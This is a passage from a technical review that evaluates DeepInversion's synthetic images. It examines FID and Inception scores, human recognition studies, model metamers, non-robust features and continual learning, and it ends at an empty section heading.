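| DGP | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| IMAGINE | 117.1 | 38.3 |

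The basic inversion resembles DeepDream, and its IS of 6.0 is close to the 6.2 that Yin and colleagues found for DeepDream. Adding feature matching greatly improves both IS and FID, which supports the view that feature statistics, and not the class score alone, bring inverted images closer to photographs.

The stored training statistics seem to lower image quality when a target photograph is available. FID is 65.9 with them and 55.4 without them, and the IS is also better without them. Wang and colleagues observe that matching the training distribution reduces quality to some extent. A likely reason is that the stored averages mix all 1,000 classes while the target supplies statistics for one picture, such as an ostrich, and an image cannot match both.

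DeepInversion has a higher IS than DGP but a worse FID. Similarly, the robust classifier's images had a higher IS than BigGAN's but a worse FID. In both cases, the method that optimises a classifier's score does better on IS, which uses another classifier's confidence.

One test suggests that shared training data contribute to this pattern. Wang and colleagues inverted a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. DeepInversion's IS was 12.3 and DGP's was 12.7, so the advantage disappeared. The evidence is limited because an Inception network trained on ImageNet's categories is poorly suited to scenes. The survey *Comparison and Analysis of Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks* also warns that the IS has known problems outside ImageNet.

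We cannot use the FID of 65.9 as an estimate for ordinary DeepInversion, whose FID could be higher or lower. Ordinary DeepInversion lacks the information about the class that the target photograph provides, which should make its FID higher. But it can spread the stored statistics over a large batch of different classes, which should make its FID lower.

### Sample size and the missing photograph baseline

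FID depends on the number of images as well as their quality. Two random samples of photographs from the same collection will have slightly different means and covariances, and because FID cannot be negative, these chance differences always raise it above zero. For one Gaussian feature with variance σ² and n images in each set, the expected FID is about 3σ²/n, or about 0.3σ² with ten images and 0.003σ² with a thousand.

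The problem is larger with many features, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Wang and colleagues estimated it from 5,000 synthetic images, five per target, and compared them with five training photographs per class. Görgün and colleagues had only 3,000 images per method. Within each paper, the methods use similar numbers of images, so the large differences between methods are probably real. But comparing the 65.9 from one paper with the 36.0 or 7.4 that Santurkar and colleagues report would be a mistake, because the sample sizes and software may differ.

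A real-against-real baseline would show how much of an FID comes from sampling alone. For the IMAGINE comparison, this would be the FID between two separate sets of 5,000 training photographs, each with five per class. If the baseline were 5, DeepInversion's 65.9 would mostly reflect real differences from photographs, but if it were 40, much of the 65.9 could be sampling error. Wang and colleagues do not report this baseline. Görgün and colleagues include photographs in their table and report CLIP's accuracy on them, but leave the FID cells blank.

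The baseline should also use the same image size, feature network and software as the synthetic set. For DeepInversion, computing the baseline in the features of the source network, a different ImageNet network and CLIP would be most useful. FIDs from different networks are not directly comparable, but dividing each by its photograph baseline would give a rough common scale. If a synthetic set's FID were near the baseline only in the source network's features, the set would match that network's statistics without resembling photographs more generally.

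## How people judge the images

Görgün and colleagues ran two studies in which people judged DeepInversion images. In the first, 58 volunteers rated and named images, and those from VITAL, the team's own method, did better than DeepInversion's. In the second, every answer people gave with the help of DeepInversion images was correct, but the task was easy and did not require them to recognise an object in those images. The team does not report how photographs would have scored in either study, so the results show how DeepInversion compares with other methods but not how close its images come to looking real.

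### The original paper's case for realism

Yin and colleagues base their claim that the images are realistic on example pictures, transfer accuracy and the Inception score. They did not run a human study. Their largest set of examples covers eight of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including brown bear, trolleybus, cheeseburger and volcano. On CIFAR-10, they call DeepInversion's images "vastly superior in realism" to DeepDream's and show a cat, a dog, a horse and a car from each method. They do not say how they chose the examples. For one application, they also adjusted the loss weights to make the images look better, so the same people tuned the images by eye and judged the result.

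Two teams have reached different conclusions about DeepInversion images. Yin and colleagues point to clouds around a balloon and water around a catamaran as realistic context. Görgün and colleagues found irrelevant background features in an image of a candle, and blue and yellow colours that dominated an image of a dog. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the classes differ and the settings may too. A few examples cannot show which is typical.

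### Rating an image next to its name

The first study had three parts, two of which used DeepInversion images. In one, participants saw a class name and scored images from 1 to 5 for how well they reflected it. The ten classes were chosen at random from ImageNet. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL's images received an order of magnitude more scores of 4 or 5 than the other methods' images.

They plot DeepInversion's scores but do not quote them in the text. If their claim means a factor of ten and applies to each method separately, at most about 10% of DeepInversion's ratings were 4 or 5, because VITAL's share cannot exceed 100%.

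Such a low share would be striking, because knowing the name makes the task easier, as Nguyen and colleagues noticed with their strange images. A viewer who reads "candle" can look for a flame and a stick of wax, and accept anything close. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the study has the largest implicit bias. They do not report pairing some images with the wrong word, which would have shown how generous the participants were.

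The question layout may have lowered DeepInversion's scores. Participants seem to have scored images from the different methods within the same question, and an unclear image of a dog may get a lower score beside a clear one than it would alone.

### Naming an image without help

In another part of the study, participants described each of nine images with a word or short phrase. They first picked one of three sets of questions, which covered the same classes but with images from different methods. For "espresso", one set had VITAL's image, another DeepInversion's and the third MACO's, so nobody saw two versions of the same class. If equal numbers of participants picked each set, about 19 people described each image and each method received about 174 answers.

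Görgün and colleagues used a language network to score how close each answer was in meaning to the true class name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods. The lowest 5% of answers scored below about 0.5 for VITAL and below 0.25 for the others.

This is the most direct human evidence on whether DeepInversion images show their class, and VITAL clearly does better. We can't tell from it how many people recognised the DeepInversion images, because a similarity score is not a share of correct answers. "Coffee" presumably gets partial credit for an espresso, and "cat" might get some for a Maltese dog. Many people would also write just "dog" under a photograph of a Maltese, so even a perfect image could score well below 1. The study could have measured the score for a real picture by including photographs, and estimated the score for a random guess by comparing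 each answer with the name of some other class.

### Choosing between two partly covered photographs

The second study used a different task, which Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues devised in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants see reference images for one part of a network, such as the output for a class. They also see two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different area. They choose the copy they think makes that part respond more strongly, and rate their confidence from 1 to 3.

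Görgün and colleagues recruited 42 people and used four randomly selected ResNet-50 classes. The counts in the table are inferred from the percentages, which are consistent with one answer per participant for each method.

| Reference images | Correct | Implied count | Confidence (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 42 of 42 | 2.81 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 42 of 42 | 2.62 |
| MACO | 92.86% | 39 of 42 | 2.51 |
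| Fourier | 90.48% | 38 of 42 | 2.45 |

DeepInversion leads MACO by three answers. If the two methods were equally helpful, three errors would all fall on the same method a quarter of the time. VITAL and DeepInversion differ only in confidence, by about eight points in total across 42 participants. Eight of them answering "somewhat confident" instead of "very confident" could produce that difference.

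Participants can do the task without recognising an object in a synthetic image. If the reference images show only patches of brown fur, a participant can still match the fur to the dog in the photograph and choose the copy in which the dog is uncovered. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) also tests prediction rather than naming, by having people predict where a feature will activate in a new image.

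### Why nearly every answer was correct

In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants who saw no reference images were still right 60% of the time on this task, compared with 50% for guessing. Always choosing the copy with the main object less covered would have scored 63%. That experiment used channels inside the network, which may respond to a colour or a texture rather than to the main object. A class output usually depends on the main object, so the same strategy should work better there.

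Fel and colleagues ran a pilot with 42 people for their study of class outputs. Participants who saw no reference images were right in 83% of trials, because one of the two squares often covered only background. For the main study, the team moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

Görgün and colleagues say they followed the protocol of both earlier papers, but do not say where they placed the squares and report no group without reference images. If such a group would have scored 83%, only 17 percentage points were left to separate the four methods. MACO's result also suggests the task was easy. People were right 92.86% of the time with MACO images, although ResNet-50 failed to recognise most of the MACO images in the main comparison.

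A harder version would still be a poor test of realism. Zimmermann and colleagues compared photographs with synthetic images as references, with 50 participants for each kind. Accuracy was about 67% with either, although the synthetic images came from the Fourier method and did not look like photographs. In an earlier study by the same group, however, people chose between two different photographs instead of two copies of one. That study, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), reports 92% accuracy with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images.

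### Whether FID and CLIP agree with people

The second study includes the same four methods as the main comparison, so it provides a small check of the automatic scores. The table uses images from ResNet-50, with DeepInversion run in batches of 64.

| Method | Human confidence | CLIP top-1 | FID in ResNet-50's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 2.81 | 66.62% | 58.79 |
| DeepInversion | 2.62 | 29.90% | 35.76 |
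| MACO | 2.51 | 12.87% | 360.74 |
| Fourier | 2.45 | 6.73% | 422.44 |

CLIP ranks the methods in the same order as human confidence, which would happen by chance one time in 24. FID swaps the top two. This swap fits the earlier argument that an FID computed in the source network's own features favours DeepInversion.

But the conclusion depends on batch size, and Görgün and colleagues do not say which size they used for the human studies. With batches of one, DeepInversion does much worse on both automatic scores. The FID ranking would then match the human ranking, while DeepInversion would rank last on CLIP. They probably used batches of 64, since they call that the best setting and used it for their other examples. The human ranking is also uncertain, because it comes from only four classes and the differences in confidence are small.

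Fel and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 174 participants and 19 classes. Seeing MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.0 to 2.5 compared with seeing no reference images, depending on whether a mask hid the images' less important areas. Fourier images gave no significant improvement. MACO images also had a better FID than Fourier images, but the difference was small for ResNetV2 (312.66 against 318.15). MACO's lead in transfer accuracy on the same images was much larger. The difference in FID gives little indication of how much more useful the MACO images were to people.

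FID and human performance seem to rank source networks differently. MACO images from ViT have a lower FID than those from ResNetV2 (241.68 against 312.66), yet participants made more mistakes on ViT than on ResNet50. Transfer accuracy is also lower for ViT, in line with the participants' results. But the mistakes may have come from ViT's responses to the covered photographs being harder to predict, rather than from the images. In the statistical model that Fel and colleagues selected, by a narrow margin, ViT is harder by the same amount in every condition, including the one with no reference images.

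Neither team computed the Inception score for its images, so these studies don't test whether the score tracks human judgement. DeepInversion scores much higher than DeepDream, which matches the visual impression Yin and colleagues describe. But they were judging their own method, so this is weak evidence.

### A direct comparison with photographs

A test of realism should include photographs and DeepInversion images in the same task. A researcher could choose 100 ImageNet classes at random and take one photograph, one DeepInversion image and one DeepDream image of each. Each participant would see only one of the three images of each class. As in the CLIP test, the researcher should use only photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly.

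Participants would first name the object in each image, then say whether they think the image is a photograph. The two questions measure different things, since people can recognise a horse in a painting without mistaking the painting for a photograph. Judges who do not know where each image came from could decide which names are correct. If people could name the breed in only 30% of dog photographs, naming it in 25% of synthetic dog images would be a good result.

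A second group could answer yes-or-no questions like those ImageNet's organisers asked their workers, such as "does this picture show a volcano?". Half the questions should name the wrong class, because otherwise someone who always says yes would appear to recognise every image.

The number of classes matters as much as the number of participants, because some classes are much easier to depict than others. If the share of people who recognise an image had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across classes, the 95% margin of error for the average would be about 7 points with 100 classes. It would be about 22 points with the ten classes in the rating task and 34 with the four in the second study, however many people took part.

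It would also help if researchers without a competing method ran the test. Görgün and colleagues had an interest in VITAL's success, and they designed both studies and produced the DeepInversion images. They chose classes at random, which guards against picking ones that favor VITAL, and DeepInversion's perfect score in the second study did not help their case. But their DeepInversion images may have been weaker than the originals. A new study could address this by using the original settings, including batches of 1,216 images.

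## What failed recognition says about features particular to one network

When an evaluating network misclassifies a DeepInversion image, the image may contain features that only the source network uses to identify the class. But low transfer accuracy has at least four other possible causes, and the tests described so far rule out only some of them. The best evidence that trained networks have features particular to them comes from model metamers, another kind of synthetic image.

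### From a wrong label to a model-specific feature

An evaluating network can fail to recognize an image for two reasons. The class evidence may be something only the source network uses, such as faint speckle that raises its "zebra" score. Or the image may contain a good zebra covered in speckle that affects the evaluating network but not the source network.

In the second case, the speckle is not a model-specific feature, because it doesn't support the class in either network. The model-specific part is that the speckle doesn't affect the source network's output, a property researchers call invariance. Blurring the image slightly would help to separate the two cases. The source network's zebra score should fall if the speckle was evidence for the class, whereas the evaluating network should recognize the zebra more easily if the speckle was only interfering.

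A network can recognize a class from a pattern that it doesn't rely on to classify photographs. For example, ResNet-50 recognizes the intended classes in DeepInversion images made in batches of one, and CLIP mostly does not. But if the patterns ResNet-50 responds to in those images never occur in photographs, they aren't evidence of how it classifies photographs.

### Four other explanations

Each of the other explanations has a control that needs little more than the finished images, some photographs or another run of the method.

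| Possible cause | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation artefacts | Repeat the synthesis with new starting noise, more updates or larger batches | Transfer accuracy rises although the source network is the same |
| A weak evaluating network | Test it on photographs that the source network classifies correctly | It misclassifies many of these too |
| Unusual colour or texture | Give photographs the colours and fine texture of the synthetic images | It misclassifies the altered photographs about as often |
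| Mismatched labels | Count broad categories, such as "dog", instead of breeds | Most of the errors disappear |

Optimisation artefacts are the hardest to exclude, because DeepInversion's loss lets the starting noise and the optimiser's path determine so much of the image. In *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu (2026) raises the same objection even to methods that match one image's features, although Shu has a rival method to promote.

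The colour and texture control estimates how much of the shortfall colour and texture could explain. If an evaluating network loses 20 points of accuracy on photographs that have DeepInversion's colours, a 20-point shortfall on the synthetic images can be explained without model-specific features. Accuracy on broad categories also needs a baseline on photographs, because broad categories make the task easier for every kind of image.

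### A second network trained from another seed

A second ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs from a different random seed, would control for several of these causes. It would be about as accurate as the source network, use the same labels and probably depend on colour and texture to a similar degree.

If this second ResNet-50 recognised 97% of the images and VGG-11 recognised 80%, few of the images would depend on one training run, and most of VGG-11's failures would come from its architecture or its weakness as a classifier. If the second ResNet-50 also recognised only 80%, about a fifth of the images would probably contain something particular to the first network's weights. Repeating the synthesis from new starting noise would still be necessary to check that an unlucky run of the optimiser did not cause the failures.

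Nguyen and colleagues used such a pair of networks for their evolved images, but Yin and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues did not use one in their DeepInversion tests. Several seeds would be better than two, and reversing the roles of the networks would show whether one of them recognizes images more readily than the other.

### Model metamers

Metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer. *MAME* (2025), a paper on metamers and human perception, explains the classic case of colour: people have three types of colour sensor, so lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical. Similarly, a model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations in a trained network as a real input does at a chosen layer.

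Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers of 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. For each photograph, they recorded the activations A at one layer. They then started from noise and adjusted the pixels over 24,000 steps to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

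where A′ stands for the synthetic image's activations. This loss compares the value of every channel at every position, whereas DeepInversion's loss compares only each channel's mean and variance. Everything the network computes after the chosen layer depends on these activations, so the network should give the metamer the same label as the photograph. Earlier layers can respond to the two images quite differently.

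People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 icons. Guessing would be correct 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people identified 89% of photographs correctly, and the online participants in this study did at least as well. Each participant saw only one version of each picture, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen its photograph.

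Human accuracy fell as the matched layer got deeper. For most networks, people could fully recognise the metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Accuracy was near chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. People's errors on these showed no reliable pattern, so the images apparently did not even suggest a related category. The networks recognised their own metamers as well as they recognised the photographs.

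The decline appeared in all ten ordinary image classifiers, including five trained on larger datasets. It also appeared in four networks trained without class labels and in two speech recognition networks.

### How the metamer study handled the other explanations

Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's better than chance on three measures. They estimated chance from a million random pairs of training images. Match quality still varied a little, but it did not predict how well people recognised the metamers. Failed optimisation is therefore unlikely to explain the failed recognition.

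A preference for texture is also unlikely to explain the failed recognition. Two of the source networks were trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose altered photographs make networks rely more on shape and less on texture, but people found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise. The 16 broad categories avoided confusion between similar breeds, and the participants' high accuracy on photographs showed that they could do the task.

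One control is relevant to DeepInversion because it added a total-variation penalty and a penalty on extreme pixel values. These penalties helped people recognise more of the metamers from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, but photographs were still far more recognisable. Smoothness penalties similar to DeepInversion's can therefore hide some of a network's peculiarities without removing them.

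Robust training, which uses photographs altered to mislead the network, helped more than the penalties did. Random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. Even with robust training, people could not fully recognise late-layer metamers from any network in the study.

### Other networks fail where people fail

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to all the other image networks and averaged their accuracy. The other networks generally did not recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, recognition by other networks correlated strongly with recognition by people. The researchers conclude that the metamers reflect invariances that are often particular to one network.

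Some of this correlation must come from depth alone, because early-layer metamers nearly copy the photograph and both people and networks recognise them, while both fail to recognise late-layer metamers. Better evidence of a link is that changes to the source network that made its metamers easier for people to recognise also made them easier for other networks. Robust networks had this effect, and so did a version of AlexNet that smooths its feature maps before reducing their resolution, although its benefit was mostly in the middle layers.

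Robust training probably removes some of the peculiarities that ordinary training leaves behind, since other networks recognise the metamers of robust networks more easily. If it had instead given the networks new invariances of their own, their metamers should have been no easier for other networks to recognise.

Low transfer accuracy is therefore a reasonable warning that people may not recognise a set of images either. The correlation is between averages over many images and networks, so one network's error on one image predicts much less. The other networks included several differently trained versions of ResNet-50, but the averages combine them with the rest and so do not isolate the effect of a new seed.

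### Matching several networks at once

If the peculiarities of single networks cause these failures, images optimised for several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching the optimiser from one network to the next every ten steps. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, then tested the resulting metamers on about 25 networks that were not used to make them. A metamer counted as recognised if the evaluating network gave it the same label as the networks used to make it.

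The table gives the results for the late layers.

| Networks matched | Appearance of the metamers | Recognition by other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | Recognisable, with some noise | High |
| Three robust convolutional networks | Clear, with a faint checkerboard pattern | High |
| Four transformers | Unnatural | Low |
| Four robust transformers | Natural | Low |

Lukas and colleagues give average recognition rates of 48% for early layers, 55% for middle layers and 42% for late layers, but don't make clear which ensembles these averages cover. These rates are high only relative to the group's previous experiments, in most of which recognition of late-layer metamers stayed below 20%.

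The gain for convolutional networks supports the idea that matching several networks removes patterns that suit only one of them. But the main single convolutional network used for comparison was VGG19, which was not in the ensemble, so part of the gain could come from using better networks rather than more of them. Metamers from each of the four members alone would be a fairer comparison.

The results for transformers are harder to explain. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers preserve the overall texture of a picture but lose fine details that convolutional networks need. The four transformers may also share patterns that other kinds of network do not use, in which case matching all four would leave these patterns in place. The mix of evaluating networks matters too, since a mostly convolutional set would favour metamers from convolutional networks.

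The robust transformers show that images can look natural and still transfer poorly, so low transfer accuracy alone cannot prove that images look wrong. The judgment that the images look natural depends on image-quality scores and the researchers' own impressions, because the study measured recognition with networks, not people.

### How far the metamer results apply to DeepInversion

The metamer results show that a standard ResNet-50, the architecture in both main DeepInversion tests, classifies with high confidence images that neither people nor most other networks recognise. DeepInversion searches the same space of images and could produce similar ones. Whether it does depends on which images its loss excludes. The DeepInversion and metamer losses each exclude some images that the other allows.

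Making a metamer uses much more information about the target than DeepInversion does. A metamer must reproduce one photograph's activations position by position, which fixes the arrangement of parts as far as the chosen layer records it. DeepInversion uses only the class and the averages over all photographs. But it penalises unusual channel averages in every normalized layer, including the first, while a late-layer metamer can produce any activations in the earlier layers. This probably explains why DeepInversion images have recognisable colours and textures when late-layer metamers often look like noise.

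Suppose we made a metamer of each of 1,216 varied photographs, all matched at the same late layer of ResNet-50. In every layer after that one, the metamers would have nearly the same channel means and variances as the photographs, so those layers would add hardly anything to the feature-statistics loss. Yet people would recognise few of the metamers. Matching the late layers' statistics is therefore not enough to make an image recognisable, and much of what makes DeepInversion images recognisable must come from the penalties on earlier layers and on noise.

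To test this, one could add DeepInversion's feature-statistics loss to the metamer loss and optimise a whole batch of images at once. If people and other networks then recognised the late-layer metamers, the stored statistics would be enough to exclude most images that only ResNet-50 recognises. If not, images that satisfy DeepInversion's loss could also be recognisable only to ResNet-50.

The transfer results suggest that ordinary DeepInversion mostly avoids such extreme cases. Other ImageNet networks recognised most of its images, whereas networks other than the source generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a ResNet-50. The metamers are thus evidence that the source network has peculiarities of its own, but they cannot show how many of these peculiarities appear in a DeepInversion image.

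Lukas and colleagues' approach allows a more direct test. We could make one set of DeepInversion images from ResNet-50 alone and another from ResNet-50 together with two or three other networks, as MixMix does, using the same number of updates for each set. If networks that weren't used to make either set recognised more of the second, features particular to ResNet-50 would be a likely cause of the recognition failures in the first.

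### Uniform colours and plain backgrounds

Yin and colleagues offer two explanations for their images' similar colours and backgrounds. If the classifier discarded background detail in training, the plain backgrounds show something about the source network, but if the shared starting noise is responsible, they are an artefact of the method.

Changing one thing at a time would distinguish these explanations. If the starting noise is responsible for the images' colours, starting from noise with a different average colour, or with large smooth patches, should change those colours. Changing only the source network should have little effect on them.

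Even if the first explanation is right, the backgrounds are weak evidence of model-specific features. Grass and water also surround many animals and boats in photographs, so other networks trained on ImageNet have probably learned the same associations. A penguin in front of plain blue may look artificial to a person but still be easy for VGG-11 to recognise. Linking the colours to failed recognition would require showing that evaluating networks fail more often on the images with the most uniform colours.

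### Old and new classes that look alike

Another limitation appeared when Yin and colleagues used their images for continual learning, in which a trained network learns new classes without forgetting the old ones. Synthetic images of the old classes replaced the original photographs. In one experiment, a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet learned either 200 bird species or 102 flower species.

The table gives the network's accuracy on the original ImageNet classes afterwards. "No old images" refers to Learning without Forgetting, which is meant to preserve the old network's outputs using only the new photographs.

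| Images of the old classes | After learning birds | After learning flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.38% | 65.10% |
| DeepInversion images | 68.35% | 72.11% |
| ImageNet photographs | 71.95% | 72.84% |

Synthetic images fell 0.7 points short of photographs when the new classes were flowers and 3.6 points short when they were birds. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes and hardly any flower classes, so the synthetic images may have worked less well where old and new classes were similar, though two experiments are not enough to establish this.

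A harder test supported the same conclusion. Yin and colleagues split the classes of a single dataset into groups and taught them to a network one group at a time. DeepInversion did about as well as Learning without Forgetting, or slightly worse. They suspect that synthetic images are more effective when the old classes differ from the new ones.

### Networks that separate synthetic images from real ones

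In *Always Be Dreaming*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause of this failure. During continual learning, the network trains on synthetic images of old classes and photographs of new ones. It can therefore distinguish old from new by whether an image is synthetic, without learning what the classes look like. When it later receives a photograph of an old class, it tends to choose a new class, because only the new classes came with photographs during that stage of training.

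They examined this in a 32-layer ResNet that learned CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, ten classes at a time. After the second group, they compared the network's final features for different sets of images, using the distance

‖(μ_a − μ_b) / σ_a‖₂

Here μ_a and μ_b are the two sets' feature means, and σ_a is the standard deviation of each feature in the first set. With DeepInversion's training procedure, real images of the first ten classes were further from synthetic images of the same classes than from real images of the next ten classes. A second measure of distance gave the same result. The network's features had come to depend more on whether an image was synthetic than on what it showed.

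Smith and colleagues changed the training so that this shortcut no longer helped. The network learned the new classes only by comparing them with one another, while a separate loss preserved the features that mattered most for the old classes. Finally, only the last layer learned to separate old classes from new ones. The table shows final accuracy on all 100 classes.

| Training method | Images of the old classes | Final accuracy |
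|---|---|---|
| All classes at once | All photographs | 69.9% |
| New classes only | None | 8.8% |
| DeepInversion's procedure | Synthetic | 10.9% |
| Smith and colleagues' procedure | Synthetic | 33.7% |
| Simple rehearsal | 2,000 photographs | 24.0% |
| Bias Correction, a stronger rehearsal method | 2,000 photographs | 45.9% |

Both procedures with synthetic images made them the same way, so the rise from 10.9% to 33.7% comes from the difference in training. When Smith and colleagues restored the ordinary classification loss for the new classes and kept their other changes, accuracy fell to 16.5%, which supports their diagnosis. The synthetic images evidently contained useful information about the old classes, even though the network could distinguish them from photographs.

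These results do not measure ordinary DeepInversion images. To save time, Smith and colleagues trained a temporary network to generate the images instead of optimising each batch of pixels directly, and that network may have added artefacts of its own. The distances also come from a network that had just trained on both kinds of image and whose training favoured separating them. An independent network might place them closer together.

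DeepInversion images may also differ detectably from photographs in ways that are not specific to the source network. For example, they might all have slight blur or a limited range of colours, whichever network they came from, and either would be enough to tell them from photographs. To test for this, a researcher could train a detector to distinguish photographs from DeepInversion images made with one ResNet-50, then try it on images from that network, from a second ResNet-50 trained with another seed, and from a DenseNet. If it detected all three sets equally well, the difference would come mainly from the method, while detecting only images from the first network would be direct evidence of patterns particular to that network.

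## Why successful recognition does not prove that the features are natural

Networks that learn from the same photographs can pick up the same patterns, including some that mean nothing to people. An image made of such patterns could pass the transfer test without looking like its class. Experiments with adversarial examples show that ordinary photographs contain such patterns. In a study of reconstructed faces, the networks used for evaluation accepted most of the images that did not resemble the right person. DeepInversion images are also good for training a second network, but that is even weaker evidence that they look natural.

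### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

During training, a classifier can reduce its loss by using any pattern that helps predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is also robust if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each picture:

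E[ min_δ y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful because it predicts the label on ordinary photographs, but changes too small for people to notice can reverse that prediction.

A simple calculation shows how a pattern too faint to see can still reliably distinguish two classes. Suppose a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs covers a picture's 150,528 pixel values. In one class, the average picture is half a brightness level (out of 255) higher at each plus and half a level lower at each minus. In the other class, it is the reverse. If each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 50 levels, nobody could see the pattern. But a network that adds the values at the pluses and subtracts those at the minuses gets an average of plus or minus 75,264, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of about 19,400. The result therefore has the right sign more than 99.9%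 of the time. Changing every value by one level in the right direction is enough to reverse the average. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent, so a real pattern this faint would be less reliable.

The key experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether real photographs contain such patterns:

1. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose a new class for it, such as "cat".
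2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labels the picture "cat". To a person, it still shows a dog.
3. Put the picture in a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

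| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "bird". A network that learned from the visible content would then label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The CIFAR-10 network scored 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have learned partly from the small changes. The patterns in those changes must also occur in ordinary photographs, or they would not have helped on the test.

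Different networks may learn the same non-robust features, which could explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues made an altered training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. Five architectures are a small sample, but we would expect this result if they share non-robust features with the ResNet-50 to different degrees.

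### What later work says about these patterns

The paper mentions two limits to its argument. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and do not teach a new network anything useful, so some adversarial examples do not depend on shared features. Goh found that a little of the accuracy in the random version comes from robust features that the alterations introduce. This is less of a problem for the fixed version, where the visible content points to the wrong class.

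A more serious challenge comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each version in four ways. One method used the labels, while the other three trained the network without them to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches or remove added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original photographs.

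The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues had found nearly equal ratios, 0.854 and 0.823, with training on labels alone. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that mainly suit one kind of training.

In their attack experiment, adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3 that had all learned from labels. They transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Changing the architecture therefore seems to be a weaker check for shared non-natural features than changing the kind of training. CLIP is trained differently from an ImageNet classifier, so we would expect its lower recognition of DeepInversion images if those images relied partly on such features. But CLIP also learned from different data,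 which could explain the lower recognition, and the attack experiment used small CIFAR-10 images, so its results may not hold for larger ones.

Other work questions whether these patterns are meaningless. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features entangled with robust ones from those that are independent artefacts of the data set. For example, a faint texture that looks like noise by itself might be part of how fur appears in photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. When they chose from a list of labels, they did well above chance on most of the images. These patterns can therefore be more or less meaningful to people, depending on what we ask them.

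### What agreement between ImageNet networks can show

When several ImageNet networks give a synthetic image the same label, they may be responding to the object, its usual background, or a faint pattern in the training photographs that nobody has noticed.

Adding more networks of the same kind does little to solve this problem. Suppose four evaluating networks each accept 10% of non-natural patterns. If their errors are independent, all four accept only one such pattern in 10,000. But if they all learned the same misleading regularity, they accept the same 10%, and a fifth network trained on the same photographs would probably accept those patterns too.

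The original test's transfer accuracy of 80% to 94% could come partly from non-natural features that the networks share. Such features can raise the class score with very small changes to the pixels, so the optimisation is likely to produce them. Jitter and the smoothness penalties suppress only some of these features.

The DeepDream results are evidence that such patterns don't fully explain the successful recognition. DeepDream could use the same patterns, yet the evaluating networks recognised few of its images, so the feature-statistics loss must have added something that other networks recognise. We can't assume that all of it is natural, because the stored statistics come from photographs and reflect all their patterns, visible or not. Matching the statistics may lead the optimiser to non-natural patterns that occur in photographs and that other networks have also learned.

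A robust classifier could help to separate these possibilities, since its training discourages the use of non-robust features. If the gap between its accuracy and that of ordinary ImageNet networks were about the same on DeepInversion images as on photographs, most of the class evidence would probably be robust. A network trained on ImageNet photographs without labels would also be useful, because it would change only the kind of training, whereas CLIP also changes the photographs. A simple classifier fitted to the network's features could choose among the 1,000 classes.

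### Faces that evaluating networks wrongly accepted

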